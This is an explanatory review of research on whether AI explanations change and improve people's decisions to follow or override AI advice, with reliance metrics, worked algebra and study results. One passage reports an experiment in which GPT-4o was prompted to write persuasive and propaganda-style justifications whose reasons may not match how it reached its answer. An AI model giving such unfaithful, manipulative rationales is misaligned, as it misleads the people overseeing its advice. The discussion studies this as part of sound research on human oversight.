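# AI explanations and human overrides: does explanation quality change decisions, and does it improve them?

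## Following, overriding and explaining AI advice

AI systems now advise people on decisions such as whether to grant bail or whether a used car is worth its price. The systems give an answer and, increasingly, an explanation of it. The person can follow the answer or override it. Researchers in human-computer interaction and explainable AI (the field that develops ways to show why a system produced an output) study how explanations change that choice and whether they improve it.

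Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, asked people to predict whether secondary-school students would pass a class. One student is 17, studies five to ten hours a week, has never failed a class, has missed school twice and wants to go to university. The language model GPT-4o predicted "Pass" and gave its reasons in four short paragraphs. It said that the clean record suggests a grasp of the material, the university plans suggest motivation, and family relationships of only moderate quality do not seem to be a hindrance. The participant reads the student's record and the model's answer and reasons, then clicks Pass or Fail. The student's actual grades determine whether the participant and the model were right.

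If GPT-4o was right, a reviewer who clicks Pass follows correct advice, and one who clicks Fail makes a mistake. If GPT-4o was wrong, a reviewer who clicks Pass repeats its error, and one who clicks Fail corrects it. Two of these four outcomes are errors. *False acceptance* means following wrong advice, and *false rejection* means overriding correct advice. Much of the literature calls them overreliance and underreliance. "Following" here means only that the final decision matches the advice, whether or not the advice persuaded the reviewer.

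Sources use the more familiar labels "false positive" and "false negative" for different things, so anyone reading a paper on AI oversight has to find out whether a "false positive rate" describes the mistakes of the AI or of whoever checks it. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, use the labels for the AI's mistakes, such as labelling a negative book review positive. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) likewise counts it as a false alarm when the AI takes an object for a person. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, instead apply this vocabulary to the checkers, which in their study were language models rather than people. They count rejecting a wrong recommendation as a hit and rejecting a correct one as a false alarm, so their false alarm is a false rejection. *Measuring the Human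 Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) uses the same convention for human checkers and counts a false alarm whenever someone changes a true statement.

### How researchers test explanations

The usual experiment needs a task with a known answer, an AI of fixed accuracy, and random assignment of participants to different displays. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) recruited 240 people in Germany and Austria who had some experience of buying or evaluating used cars. Each participant judged 16 listings as reasonable or overpriced after being shown photographs, specifications and a verdict from the language model GPT-5.1. Three automotive experts had already determined the correct answers without seeing the AI's verdicts. The researchers then put together a pool of 64 listings on which the AI was right exactly 75% of the time. They randomly assigned participants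 to see the verdict alone, the verdict with a written explanation, or one of two fuller displays that added separate verdicts from the photographs and from the specifications.

Fixing the accuracy of the advice matters because explained advice might otherwise be more accurate too, and nobody could tell whether the explanation or the accuracy had influenced people. Random assignment similarly guards against differences between the participants.

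The participants who saw the verdict alone had *bare advice*, with no explanation and no confidence score. Their decisions fell into the four outcomes like this, as shares of all decisions:

| | Person follows | Person overrides |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice correct** | Correct following: 50.8% | False rejection: 24.2% |
| **Advice wrong** | False acceptance: 14.1% | Correct override: 10.9% |

An override was more than twice as likely to turn a correct answer into a wrong one as to fix a wrong one, largely because there was three times as much correct advice to override. The rates within each row are more informative. These participants followed 67.8% of the correct verdicts and about 56% of the wrong ones. The gap of roughly 12 percentage points is a simple measure of *discrimination*, which is how well a person's choices to follow or override separate correct advice from wrong advice. The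 gap is zero for someone who follows all advice, and zero on average for someone who decides by flipping a coin.

The *recovery rate* is the share of wrong AI answers that a person replaces with the right one. Here it was 43.8%. When a question has only two options, every override of wrong advice is a recovery, but with more options a person can reject one wrong answer and pick another.

Mishra and colleagues recorded one answer per listing, with the advice already on the screen, and so did Marusich and colleagues. Because the groups were formed at random and differed only in what they saw, comparing them shows how an explanation affects a group, but not how the advice affected any particular decision. A participant who agrees with the AI that a car is overpriced may have thought so before reading the advice.

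The alternative is to ask twice. In what psychologists call a judge-advisor design, the person answers alone, then sees the advice, then gives a final answer. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, used it with 200 people who had to tell genuine hotel reviews from fabricated ones. The first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. The researchers set aside the four in which the advice merely confirmed the first answer and drew two measures from the rest:

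- *Relative AI reliance* covers the cases where the first answer was wrong and the advice correct. It is the share of them in which the person switched to the advice.
- *Relative self-reliance* covers the cases where the first answer was right and the advice wrong. It is the share of them in which the person stuck to the first answer.

When the display also highlighted the words that most influenced the AI's judgement, relative AI reliance rose from 29.6% to 38.9%, a borderline statistically significant difference. Relative self-reliance barely changed (71.9% without highlights, 69.5% with them). The highlights seem to have led people to accept correct advice more often without making them abandon many more of their own correct answers. Detecting this required collecting more than one answer per review.

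The two-step design also lets researchers study the person's state of mind before the advice arrives. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) analyzes 206 decisions, made by 27 people, in which the first answer differed from the AI's. The more confident people were in their first answer, the less often they switched to the AI's. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) includes the person's own prediction in the definition of reliance, because researchers need it to compare the result with the best possible combination of the person's and the AI's information.

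Schemmer and colleagues' measures have two drawbacks. They leave out cases where the person and the AI start with the same mistake, although catching an error one would have made oneself is surely part of an overseer's job. They also require people to answer before seeing the AI's advice, which may change how they treat it.

When people answer only after seeing the AI's advice, a group without AI help can stand in for their missing first answers. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) sets out a method that compares, for each case, the share of unaided people who disagree with the AI and the share of advised people who do. If 40% disagree unaided and 10% disagree after the advice, three quarters of the disagreement has disappeared. The result is an estimate for each case and does not show which individuals changed their answers.

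*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies. Of these, 20 used a design with two or more steps and four showed the advice from the start, so at least two used both. Designs with several steps were so common partly because the review included only studies with objective measures of appropriate reliance, and several of those measures require an answer given before the advice.

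### Kinds of explanation

Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, distinguish two common families. Feature-based explanations show which parts of the input counted most, for instance by highlighting words in a text or laying a heatmap over an image. Example-based explanations show other cases, such as earlier students with similar records and their results. Casolin and colleagues also count counterfactuals as example-based. These describe a changed input that would have changed the output, for example that with three failed classes, the prediction would have been Fail. A rule states conditions that lead to an answer, such as "no failed classes and fewer than ten absences: Pass". A *narrative explanation* is a rationale in ordinary prose, now usually written by a language model, like GPT-4o's paragraphs about the 17-year-old.

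These forms also differ in how closely they connect to the system they explain. If a model is simple enough, the explanation can be the full model itself, which is exact but often too much to take in. Most other methods produce approximate explanations after the fact. LIME, which produced the highlights for Schemmer and colleagues, fits a simple model to the inputs and outputs of the complicated one, then uses the simple model to estimate how important each word was. The connection is looser still when a language model first answers "Pass" and then writes out reasons, because nothing in that procedure guarantees that the reasons describe the computation behind the answer.

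### Four meanings of "quality"

People may call an explanation good for any of four properties. *Faithfulness* is how accurately the explanation describes what produced the AI's output. *Factual correctness* is whether its statements about the case and the world are true. *Perceived quality* is how clear, convincing or satisfying readers rate it. *Usefulness for the decision* is whether it helps the reader follow correct advice and override wrong advice.

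An explanation can do well on one of these and badly on another. Marusich and colleagues had GPT-4o justify its predictions in three styles: neutral, persuasive, and what their prompt called "a propaganda and logical fallacies style". In the persuasive version, the 17-year-old will pass *despite* having parents who only finished high school. In the propaganda version, the same schooling shows that the family values education, and it sets the student on the road to success. Both versions state the parents' schooling correctly and predict "Pass", but they can hardly both be faithful unless the change of style also reversed how the model weighed that schooling. Neither version gives a reviewer much help in judging whether this "Pass" is wrong, since the model could evidently argue for it whether it treated the schooling as a disadvantage or an advantage.

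An explanation can also be faithful to the model but seem wrong to an expert. Bansal and colleagues recall a medical model whose explanation revealed that it treated a history of asthma as lowering the risk of dying from pneumonia. A doctor would think that a terrible reason, but the explanation accurately described what the model had learned. It was useful because it led medical experts to suspect a spurious correlation.

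Readers can report an explanation's perceived quality more easily than its other properties, but it can mislead them. *Towards Effective Human-AI Collaboration* (He, 2025) observes that using analogies and conversational interfaces to explain AI advice may give people an illusion of understanding, which can lead to false acceptance. Raees and Papangelis also note that an explanation can be incorrect when the advice is correct, and correct when the advice is wrong.

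### The hope that explanations would expose errors

The original argument for explaining AI advice was that reviewers would notice when an explanation made no sense, override the advice in those cases, and follow it otherwise. Early experiments looked encouraging, since people with explained advice did better than people working alone. But *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) raises the possibility that the explanations had just led people to trust the advice blindly.

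Bansal and colleagues saw that the early studies they collected could not settle whether explanations improve people's judgment, because the AI was nearly always much more accurate than the people. In one study, on deceptive reviews, people were right 51.1% of the time unaided and 74.6% with explained advice, while the AI was right 87.0% of the time. Anything that makes people follow such an AI more often will raise their accuracy, and using the AI alone would raise accuracy further.

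Their own experiment removed that advantage by using items on which the AI did about as well as people working alone. They recruited 1,626 crowd workers for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, judging whether book reviews were positive, and answering questions from the American law-school admission test. The AI scored 84% on the reviews and 65% on the law questions. The comparison group saw the AI's answer with a confidence score, a tougher baseline than the answer alone. Other groups also saw highlighted passages or, for the law questions, a justification of at most two sentences. A team member prepared the justifications by hand because the researchers found no automated method that produced reasonable ones. On the review tasks, workers earned a bonus for scoring above 90%, which they could not do by blindly following the AI.

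On the beer reviews, people who saw the AI's answer and confidence score reached 89% accuracy, better than the AI and better than unaided people (82%). People who also saw highlights reached 88%. No kind of explanation significantly beat the confidence score on any of the three tasks. The average hid opposing effects, because explaining the AI's chosen answer tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right and, on the beer reviews and law questions, less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, the highlights helped even when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most people could spot those errors unaided.

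On the beer reviews, 53% of participants found a researcher's hand-picked highlights useful, compared with 38% for the automatic ones, but accuracy did not differ significantly between the two.

Bansal and colleagues acknowledged that their participants were not specialists and saw the advice before trying each item themselves. Seeing the advice first, often laid directly over the text, makes it hard to think independently. The study is also old for this field, and highlighted words from a 2020 classifier have little in common with the fluent prose that language models now attach to their answers.

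Studies of newer AI systems partly support the old worry that explanations make people follow AI advice without improving their decisions. Marusich and colleagues compared GPT-4o's written explanations with advice alone in a study of 320 people. Neutral explanations made people follow the AI more often but did not significantly change accuracy. Mishra and colleagues found that explanations increased correct decisions by about three percentage points. The gain came from people following correct verdicts more often, 74.6% of the time with an explanation and 69.9% without. People overrode 37.7% of wrong verdicts with an explanation and 40.0% without, so there was no sign that explanations made the AI's errors easier to catch.

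## How changes in following become changes in accuracy

GPT-4o's neutral explanations made people follow its predictions more often without significantly changing their accuracy. To find out why, Marusich and colleagues separated the cases where GPT-4o was right from those where it was wrong. Much of the additional following seemed to occur when it was wrong, so people's gains on some students were offset by losses on others. Simple algebra shows when such gains and losses cancel.

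### Accuracy as a function of following

Take a task with two possible answers and an AI whose accuracy is p. Let H be the share of correct advice that a person follows and F the share of wrong advice that the person follows. The person can be right by following correct advice or by overriding wrong advice, so the accuracy of the final decisions is

A = pH + (1 − p)(1 − F).

The overall rate of following, r, counts correct and wrong advice together:

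r = pH + (1 − p)F.

Adding the two equations removes F, which leaves

A = 2pH + (1 − p) − r.

Each additional piece of correct advice a person follows makes one more decision right, and each additional piece of wrong advice makes one more wrong. Accuracy therefore stays the same when an increase in following is split evenly between correct and wrong advice. If r rises and H does not change, all the additional following is of wrong advice, so accuracy falls by as much as following rose.

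With more than two options, the recovery rate replaces 1 − F in the first equation, and the last equation no longer holds.

In this invented example, the extra advice people follow when given an explanation is split almost evenly between correct and wrong advice. An AI gives advice on 1,000 two-option cases and is right on 600 of them (p = 0.6). With bare advice, people follow 80% of the correct advice and 50% of the wrong advice. With an explanation, they follow 88% and 63%.

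| | Bare advice | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice followed (of 600) | 480 | 528 |
| Wrong advice followed (of 400) | 200 | 252 |
| All advice followed | 680 (68%) | 780 (78%) |
| Correct final decisions | 680 (68.0%) | 676 (67.6%) |

The explanation led people to follow the AI in 100 more cases. The AI was right in 48 of them and wrong in 52, so people made four fewer correct decisions overall. A researcher would report a large effect if they measured only following, but probably none if they measured only accuracy.

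### How much accuracy a rate of following allows

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, work out the best and worst accuracy possible at each rate of following AI advice. In one of their examples, an AI is right on seven cases out of ten and a person follows it on seven. If those are the seven correct ones, the person also overrides all three errors and scores 100%. If the person instead overrides three correct recommendations, they score 40%. The fact that someone follows 70% of the advice is therefore very weak evidence of how well they decide.

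How often people follow the AI limits their accuracy most tightly at the extremes. A perfect score requires following the AI exactly as often as it is right, since anyone who overrides more often must be overriding some correct advice. A person who follows it less than 2p − 1 of the time, where p is the AI's accuracy, cannot even match the AI. That threshold is 40% for an AI that is right 70% of the time and 80% for one that is right 90% of the time. An overseer who overrides a quarter of the more accurate AI's answers will therefore do worse than the AI alone, however good the overseer's judgment. There is no such threshold for following too often. Someone who overrides only one answer in twenty can still beat the AI if most of those overrides are right.

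Schoeffer and colleagues also calculate the expected accuracy of a person who cannot tell correct advice from wrong advice at all, so that H and F are equal. It is (1 − p) + (2p − 1)r. For any AI that does better than a coin flip, this rises steadily with r and reaches the AI's own accuracy when the person follows all of its advice. People who learn nothing from an explanation except to follow more often will therefore become more accurate. On average they will not beat the AI, although they may do so by luck in a small study. If the AI is right on seven of ten cases and a person follows its advice on seven chosen at random, the person has about an 18% chance of beating it.

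Rewriting the accuracy formula separates this effect from any real improvement in judgment:

A = (1 − p) + (2p − 1)r + 2p(1 − p)(H − F).

The last term is the accuracy that the person's discrimination adds. In the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, explanations raised following from about 67.4% to 71.5%. At p = 0.75, each additional point of following adds half a point of accuracy, even if the extra verdicts followed are picked at random. This accounts for roughly two of the three points that accuracy gained. The remaining point comes from a slightly wider gap between H and F, which grew from 9.9 to 12.3 percentage points.

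People sometimes do no better than if they had overridden the AI at random. Schoeffer and colleagues applied their framework to a 2021 experiment by Liu, Lai and Tan, in which the AI was right about 67% of the time. Participants who saw static explanations followed the AI in 85.9% of cases and were right in 61.5% of all cases. If they had overridden it equally often but at random, they would have been right in about 62.5%.

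Schoeffer and colleagues propose comparing studies with a quality score, Q, which runs from 0 for the worst accuracy possible at a given rate of following to 1 for the best. The expected score for random overriding varies with the rate of following and is often not 0.5. If the AI is right 70% of the time, a person who follows 70% of its advice at random has an expected Q of 0.3, and one who follows 30% at random has an expected Q of 0.7. A low Q may therefore reflect a high rate of following more than poor judgment, so a fair comparison measures each Q against the score expected from random overriding at the same rate.

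### Readier to follow, or better at judging

In the invented example, the gap between H and F shrank from 30 points to 25, but discrimination didn't necessarily get worse. As people approach following everything, both rates approach 100% and the gap has to close. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, has a measure that accounts for this.

The theory separates sensitivity from bias, as *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality* (2025) explains. Sensitivity is how well a judge distinguishes signal from noise, and bias is how much evidence the judge wants before saying yes. For AI advice, the signal is that the advice is correct, and saying yes means following it. A reviewer judges how sound each piece of advice seems and follows it if it passes a threshold. Correct advice tends to seem sounder than wrong advice,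 but the two overlap, so lowering the threshold raises both H and F. Only greater sensitivity can raise H without also raising F.

The usual measure of sensitivity is

d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A proportion of 50% gives z = 0, and 80% gives z = 0.84. With bare advice, then, d′ in the example is 0.84 − 0 = 0.84. With the explanation it is 1.175 − 0.332, which is again 0.84. People became readier to follow the AI and no better at telling when it was right.

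Some researchers, like Chen and colleagues, instead treat wrong advice as the signal and an override as the "yes". The hit rate is then 1 − F and the false-alarm rate is 1 − H, which gives the same d′. A more serious problem is that d′ assumes normally distributed impressions with the same spread for correct and wrong advice. If that is false, d′ can change when only the threshold has moved. *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality* uses A′ instead, which doesn't assume normal distributions and runs from 0.5 for no discrimination to 1 for perfect discrimination.

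Whether a lower threshold helps depends on the threshold people start with. A reviewer with a d′ of 0.84, working with an AI that is right 60% of the time, can reach at most about 68% accuracy by changing the threshold, and does so by following the AI about 70% of the time. The reviewers in the example were already near this maximum before they saw an explanation, so they had little to gain from following more. If the AI had been right 90% of the time, the same changes in H and F would have raised their accuracy from 77.0% to 82.9%, which is still below the 90% they would have reached by always following the AI.

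Real reviewers often start out too reluctant to follow the AI. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) pools ten datasets, with more than 41,000 decisions on matters such as skin lesions, deepfakes and rearrest. When the AI contradicted a person's own judgment and was right, people adopted its answer only 34% of the time. When it contradicted them and was wrong, they kept their own answer 80% of the time. Those rates give a d′ of about 0.43, which means people were poor at telling right advice from wrong, and their threshold for switching was also too high. The AI was right in about 62% of these disagreements, while people's final answers were right in about 52%. An explanation that only made people switch to the AI's answer more often could therefore have made them more accurate.

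In a lending experiment, the changes cancelled out, much as in the invented example. Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked 121 lay people to accept or reject 12 loan applications. The AI's recommendation was correct for eight. One group saw only the recommendation. A second also saw predicted outcomes, meaning the financial result the AI expected from each choice, and a third saw how much weight the model gave each feature, such as income or credit score.

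People shown predicted outcomes followed 70.9% of the wrong recommendations, compared with 62.0% for people given bare advice. They also followed more of the correct ones, 83.8% compared with roughly 80% (the latter calculated from the accuracy formula). The gain of about four points on the eight applications with correct recommendations almost exactly offset the loss of about nine points on the four with wrong ones, so accuracy was 65.5% with predicted outcomes and 65.9% with bare advice. Accepting every recommendation would have given an accuracy of 66.7%.

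The increase in following occurred mainly when the predicted outcome was a loss and the AI advised against lending. Jakubik and colleagues had expected this because people tend to feel losses more strongly than equal gains. But the study was a small pilot, and the rise in false acceptance was not statistically significant (p = 0.14). Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups either (p = 0.70), though the sample was too small to rule out a modest benefit or harm.

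### The break-even accuracy

Researchers usually choose how accurate the AI is in these experiments. A real system may be more or less accurate, and its accuracy may fall on unfamiliar cases. If a study reports results separately for correct and wrong advice, readers can estimate how the comparison between two displays would change with a more or less accurate AI.

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports such results for lay people who tried to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles. Each participant saw 12 images, and the AI was right on 10. The table shows how accuracy with AI help differed from unaided accuracy, in percentage points.

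| | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare advice with a confidence score | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Language-model explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Each overall gain in accuracy is an average of the changes when the AI was right and when it was wrong, weighted by how often each happened. With bare advice, accuracy rose by 8.6 on the 10 in 12 images the AI got right and fell by 14.6 on the 2 in 12 it got wrong. The weighted average is a gain of 4.7, which matches the observed 4.8 apart from rounding. Explanations did more harm than bare advice when the AI was wrong, but they still produced a larger overall gain because the AI was wrong on only one image in six.

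Compared with bare advice, the explanations added 4.8 points when the AI was right and took away another 6.5 when it was wrong. If those effects stayed constant, the advantage would vanish at the accuracy p for which

4.8p = 6.5(1 − p),

or p = 6.5/11.3, about 58%. With a less accurate AI, people would do better with bare advice.

By the same arithmetic, bare advice makes people more accurate than no advice only if the AI is right more than about 63% of the time. For advice with explanations, the threshold is about 61%. At 58%, both would leave people less accurate than if they had judged the images alone. On these figures, whatever the AI's accuracy, either advice with explanations or no advice would produce more correct answers than bare advice.

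This assumes that the four effects stay the same as the AI's accuracy changes, and they may well not. Schoeffer and colleagues cite work by Dunning and colleagues (2024) that found people following highly accurate systems too much and less accurate ones too little. Someone who sees an AI fail repeatedly will probably start to discount its explanations, which would shrink both the gains and the losses. A weaker model would also make different mistakes. It might fail on easy images, where even a lay person can see that the reasons don't fit, or it might give wrong answers with less confidence.

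The losses are also hard to estimate, because each participant saw only two wrong predictions. Xu and colleagues report a 95% confidence interval of 0.3 to 9.3 points for the additional loss under language-model explanations. That uncertainty alone could move the break-even accuracy a long way. The 58% is best taken as an illustration of how the comparison depends on the AI, not as a safety threshold for designers.

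### When one error costs more than the other

Accuracy counts a false acceptance and a false rejection as one mistake each. In practice one of them may be far more expensive. If a false rejection costs c_R and a false acceptance costs c_A, the average cost per decision is

p(1 − H)c_R + (1 − p)F c_A.

Two interfaces with equal accuracy can differ widely on this measure. Schoeffer and colleagues imagine an AI that is right on 70 cases out of 100, and two kinds of explanation that each raise people's accuracy from 50% to 60%. With the first kind, people follow only 30 pieces of advice, all of them correct, so they make 40 false rejections and no false acceptances. With the second kind, people follow 90 pieces of advice, and the 10 they override are all correct, so they make 10 false rejections and 30 false acceptances. Both groups make 40 mistakes and so have the same accuracy, but the first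 kind of explanation is better if false acceptances do more harm, and the second is better if false rejections do.

The trade-off is less even in the dermatology study. Adding language-model explanations to the advice would prevent about 40 false rejections per 1,000 images but cause about 11 more false acceptances. The explanations are the better choice unless a false acceptance is more than about 3.7 times as harmful as a false rejection.

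Schoeffer and colleagues suggest using F-scores when accepting wrong advice and rejecting correct advice are not equally harmful. An F-score, a measure from machine learning, combines two rates, here the share of followed advice that was correct and the share of correct advice that people followed. A variant called F0.5 puts more weight on avoiding wrong advice. But neither rate directly counts correct overrides. A person who approves everything from an AI with 70% accuracy gets a standard F-score of 82% without catching any errors. If the reviewer is there to catch errors, it seems safer to state explicitly how harmful each kind of mistake is.

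False acceptances may need to be weighed differently from one another because their consequences differ. A person can wrongly agree with an AI that calls a melanoma harmless or one that calls a harmless mole a melanoma. The first mistake may delay cancer treatment, while the second may lead to an unnecessary doctor's visit. In Xu and colleagues' study, most of the improvement with AI help, across all the displays, was on harmless moles. People raised fewer false alarms about cancer, which is useful, but a count of correct answers gives avoiding a false alarm the same weight as finding a melanoma.

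## What readers take for a good explanation

A developer choosing between two ways of explaining an AI's advice can ask readers which they find clearer or more satisfying. This approach is easy, doesn't require a task with a known answer, and is common. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) cites a review which found that much of the research on explanations relies on questionnaires and interviews about user satisfaction. But readers respond to several features of a text that may have little to do with whether it helps them decide.

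### Reasons that contain no information

People sometimes seem satisfied just to get a reason. In 1978 the psychologist Ellen Langer and her colleagues found that people accepted an uninformative excuse for a small inconvenience. They proposed that people examine a reason carefully only when something prompts them to.

A *placebic explanation* of AI advice likewise has the form of a reason but gives the reader no new information. Shymanski and colleagues wrote some for a program that teaches people when to start drawing Social Security, the American state pension. When the best age was 70, the placebic explanation was that filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run. The informative explanation was that the person would live a long time and that filing later increases the monthly payments.

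Shymanski and colleagues review earlier experiments that had mixed results on whether such empty reasons work when a machine gives them. Eiband and colleagues (2019) found that placebic explanations raised trust in a system for healthy choices as much as real ones did. Pias and colleagues (2024) found that people agreed with an AI classifier considerably more often with placebic explanations than with no explanation, so these explanations can affect decisions as well as ratings. But Liu (2021) found that placebic explanations increased trust only when people thought a human had given them. Similarly, Lee and colleagues (2022) found that placebic explanations made human comment moderators seem less biased, but not AI moderators.

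In Shymanski and colleagues' experiment, 189 people chose filing ages for fictional individuals and couples. Everyone practised on ten scenarios and saw the best ages after each one. A third also received informative explanations, a third placebic ones, and a third none. They then took a test on ten new scenarios without explanations. People who received informative explanations missed the best age by 2.52 years on average, compared with 3.05 years for the placebic group and 2.87 for the group with no explanations. Only the difference between the informative and placebic groups was statistically significant. Yet those two groups were equally satisfied with the AI agent.

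This is weaker evidence against questionnaires than it sounds, because two of the three statements in that rating were about whether people had enjoyed the agent, which is a poor test of its explanations. When the researchers asked whether the explanations had helped, the informative ones scored somewhat higher, though the difference was not significant. The placebic explanations also did not make people more satisfied with the practice session than no explanation did.

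Participants filled in the questionnaire after the test, which had shown them their errors and bonus payments. Those who had done well rated the explanations higher, whichever kind they had received. A satisfaction score may therefore partly measure how well people think they did. The experiment tested whether people learned a task, and participants did not have to decide whether to follow advice.

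In other studies, adding an explanation sometimes raised trust and sometimes lowered it. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), people trusted a system for optimisation tasks more when it came with an explanation, whether as rules, a visualisation or prose. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), people trusted a very accurate classifier less once they saw explanations. The researchers thought this was because people had expected human-like reasoning and the explanations did not show any. Explanations made no difference for a very inaccurate classifier, because people distrusted it anyway.

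### Length and expressed confidence

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tests whether longer explanations make people more confident in an answer. The researchers collected answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o to multiple-choice and trivia questions, and deliberately included many on which the models were unsure. The models answered only 50% to 63% of the questions correctly. In the experiment on length, 179 people each saw 40 answers and estimated the probability that each was correct.

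The researchers had the models express one of three levels of confidence: "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure". Each level came in three lengths. The shortest version gave only the answer and the level of confidence, in about nine words. The short explanations had a median length of 24 to 34 words, depending on the model, and the long ones 64 to 115.

People were more confident in an answer with a short explanation than in one with none, and more confident still when the explanation was long, but they did not get better at telling correct answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured this ability with the area under the curve (AUC), which here is the probability that a person rates a randomly chosen correct answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The AUC was 0.57 for the short explanations, at nine words, and 0.54 for the long ones, at roughly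 a hundred words.

Both figures are low partly because of the design. The researchers balanced the three levels of confidence across the questions, so expressed confidence did not indicate whether an answer was right, yet it still strongly affected people's ratings. In a separate experiment with the models' ordinary explanations, the AUC was about 0.6. The models' internal probabilities did much better, at about 0.75 to 0.78, so they contained useful information about the models' errors that the explanations did not convey.

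Expressed confidence can help people judge answers if it is accurate. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by keeping only the ratings of answers whose wording conveyed a confidence that matched the model's internal probability. In that subset, people's ratings separated correct from wrong answers better than with ordinary explanations.

On the multiple-choice questions, participants also gave their own answers after seeing the model's. They followed the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions, so their overrides made them slightly less accurate on average. All three models are now old, and newer ones would get many more of these questions right, so people's high confidence would be less mistaken. Readers' tendency to mistake a long answer for a well-founded one is less likely to have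 changed.

### Explanations that mention goals

People also like explanations that refer to a purpose. In *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, Gyevnar, Droop and colleagues (2025) had 54 people watch short animations of traffic and explain what a blue car did. The researchers asked for counterfactuals, *teleological* explanations (the car's goals) and *mechanistic* explanations (the causes that influenced the car). Another 382 people then rated how detailed, complete and satisfying the explanations were.

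In one scene, the car turns right and stops for pedestrians. A goal-based explanation, that the car was obeying traffic laws and keeping the pedestrians safe, scored 4.8 out of 5. A counterfactual explanation, that the car could have sped up immediately without the pedestrians, scored 4.33. Across all 14 scenes, goal-based and mechanistic explanations both scored higher on average than counterfactual ones. These differences were small, and ratings varied far more within each kind of explanation than between kinds. For example, "It just followed the directions," another goal-based explanation of the pedestrian scene, scored 2.06.

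Ratings depended more on what raters noticed in an explanation than on the kind the writer intended. The more raters thought an explanation referred to the car's goals, desires or intentions, the better they rated it, even if the writer had meant to give causes or counterfactuals. This perception was the best predictor of both perceived quality and trust. Longer explanations also scored higher, but counterfactuals got low ratings despite being the longest on average. It made no difference whether the writer thought a person or a computer was driving.

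Raters' preference for explanations that mention goals may come partly from Gyevnar and colleagues' study design. They told the writers where the car was heading but did not tell the raters, so an explanation that mentioned a goal may have given raters information they lacked. To get counterfactuals, they asked writers to describe changes that would make the car act differently, and the responses may have answered that request well but explained poorly what the car did. Because the cars were animations, a high rating is not evidence that an explanation was faithful to a real driving system.

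By contrast, *Features of Explainability* (2022) found that people were more satisfied with counterfactual explanations than causal ones, and liked causal explanations even less than no explanation. Gyevnar and colleagues point out that research favouring counterfactuals has mostly used very simple algorithms, such as one that decides whether a driver is over the alcohol limit. They suggest that people treat a self-driving car more like an agent and so want to know what it is trying to do. If that is right, a designer can't assume that people will prefer the same kind of explanation for different systems.

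### Whether ratings predict decisions

An early experiment directly compared people's preferences with their decisions. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, showed crowd workers photographs of meals and asked whether fat made up at least a certain share of the nutrients. A simulated AI gave advice that was right 75% of the time. The advice came with one of two kinds of explanation, and 65 people saw both kinds, one in each half of the session. The *deductive* explanation listed the main ingredients the AI had recognised. The *inductive* explanation showed four photographs of other meals the AI considered similar.

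Most people preferred the ingredient lists to the photographs (63%) and had more trust in the AI that provided lists (65%). Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two formats. When the AI was right, people were right 81% of the time with lists and 78% with photographs, a difference that could easily be chance. When the AI was wrong, the less popular format helped people more. They were right 63% of the time with photographs and 48% with lists.

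The photographs could make a mistake easy to see. In one case the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, and the reader could compare the churros with four plates that looked rather different. The lists could also reveal mistakes, such as by including bacon when the photograph showed beets, but people caught fewer mistakes with the lists.

People's preferences also depended on what they were doing. Buçinca and colleagues asked another 183 people to predict the AI's decisions instead of making their own, which forced them to study the explanations. This time 62% preferred the photographs. So did eight of 11 people who made their own decisions while thinking aloud, perhaps because talking about the explanations also made them pay more attention. A developer who collected ratings under these conditions would have chosen the photographs instead.

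People who saw either kind of explanation were right 74% of the time, compared with 68% for those who got advice alone, so the experiment doesn't show that explanations are useless. But the advice-only group had only 19 people, and the experiment is old and used a simulated AI.

*The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (Chae, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found a similar mismatch, but there is a problem with its numbers. It studied process monitoring, in which an AI predicts how a business process will turn out. The 179 participants judged four loan applications with the help of an AI that was right on two. They decided once with only the AI's prediction and a label giving the AI's accuracy as 96% or 63%, and again after seeing an explanation. Each person saw one style of explanation: the features that mattered most, an if-then rule, or a counterfactual.

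People found the rules most satisfying and easiest to understand, but rules did not significantly change their accuracy. They liked the counterfactuals least, but made 0.31 more correct decisions out of four after seeing them. Feature explanations made people follow the AI slightly less often, with no significant change in accuracy. Because the AI was right exactly half the time, the gain with counterfactuals would have to come from people getting better at telling when it was right.

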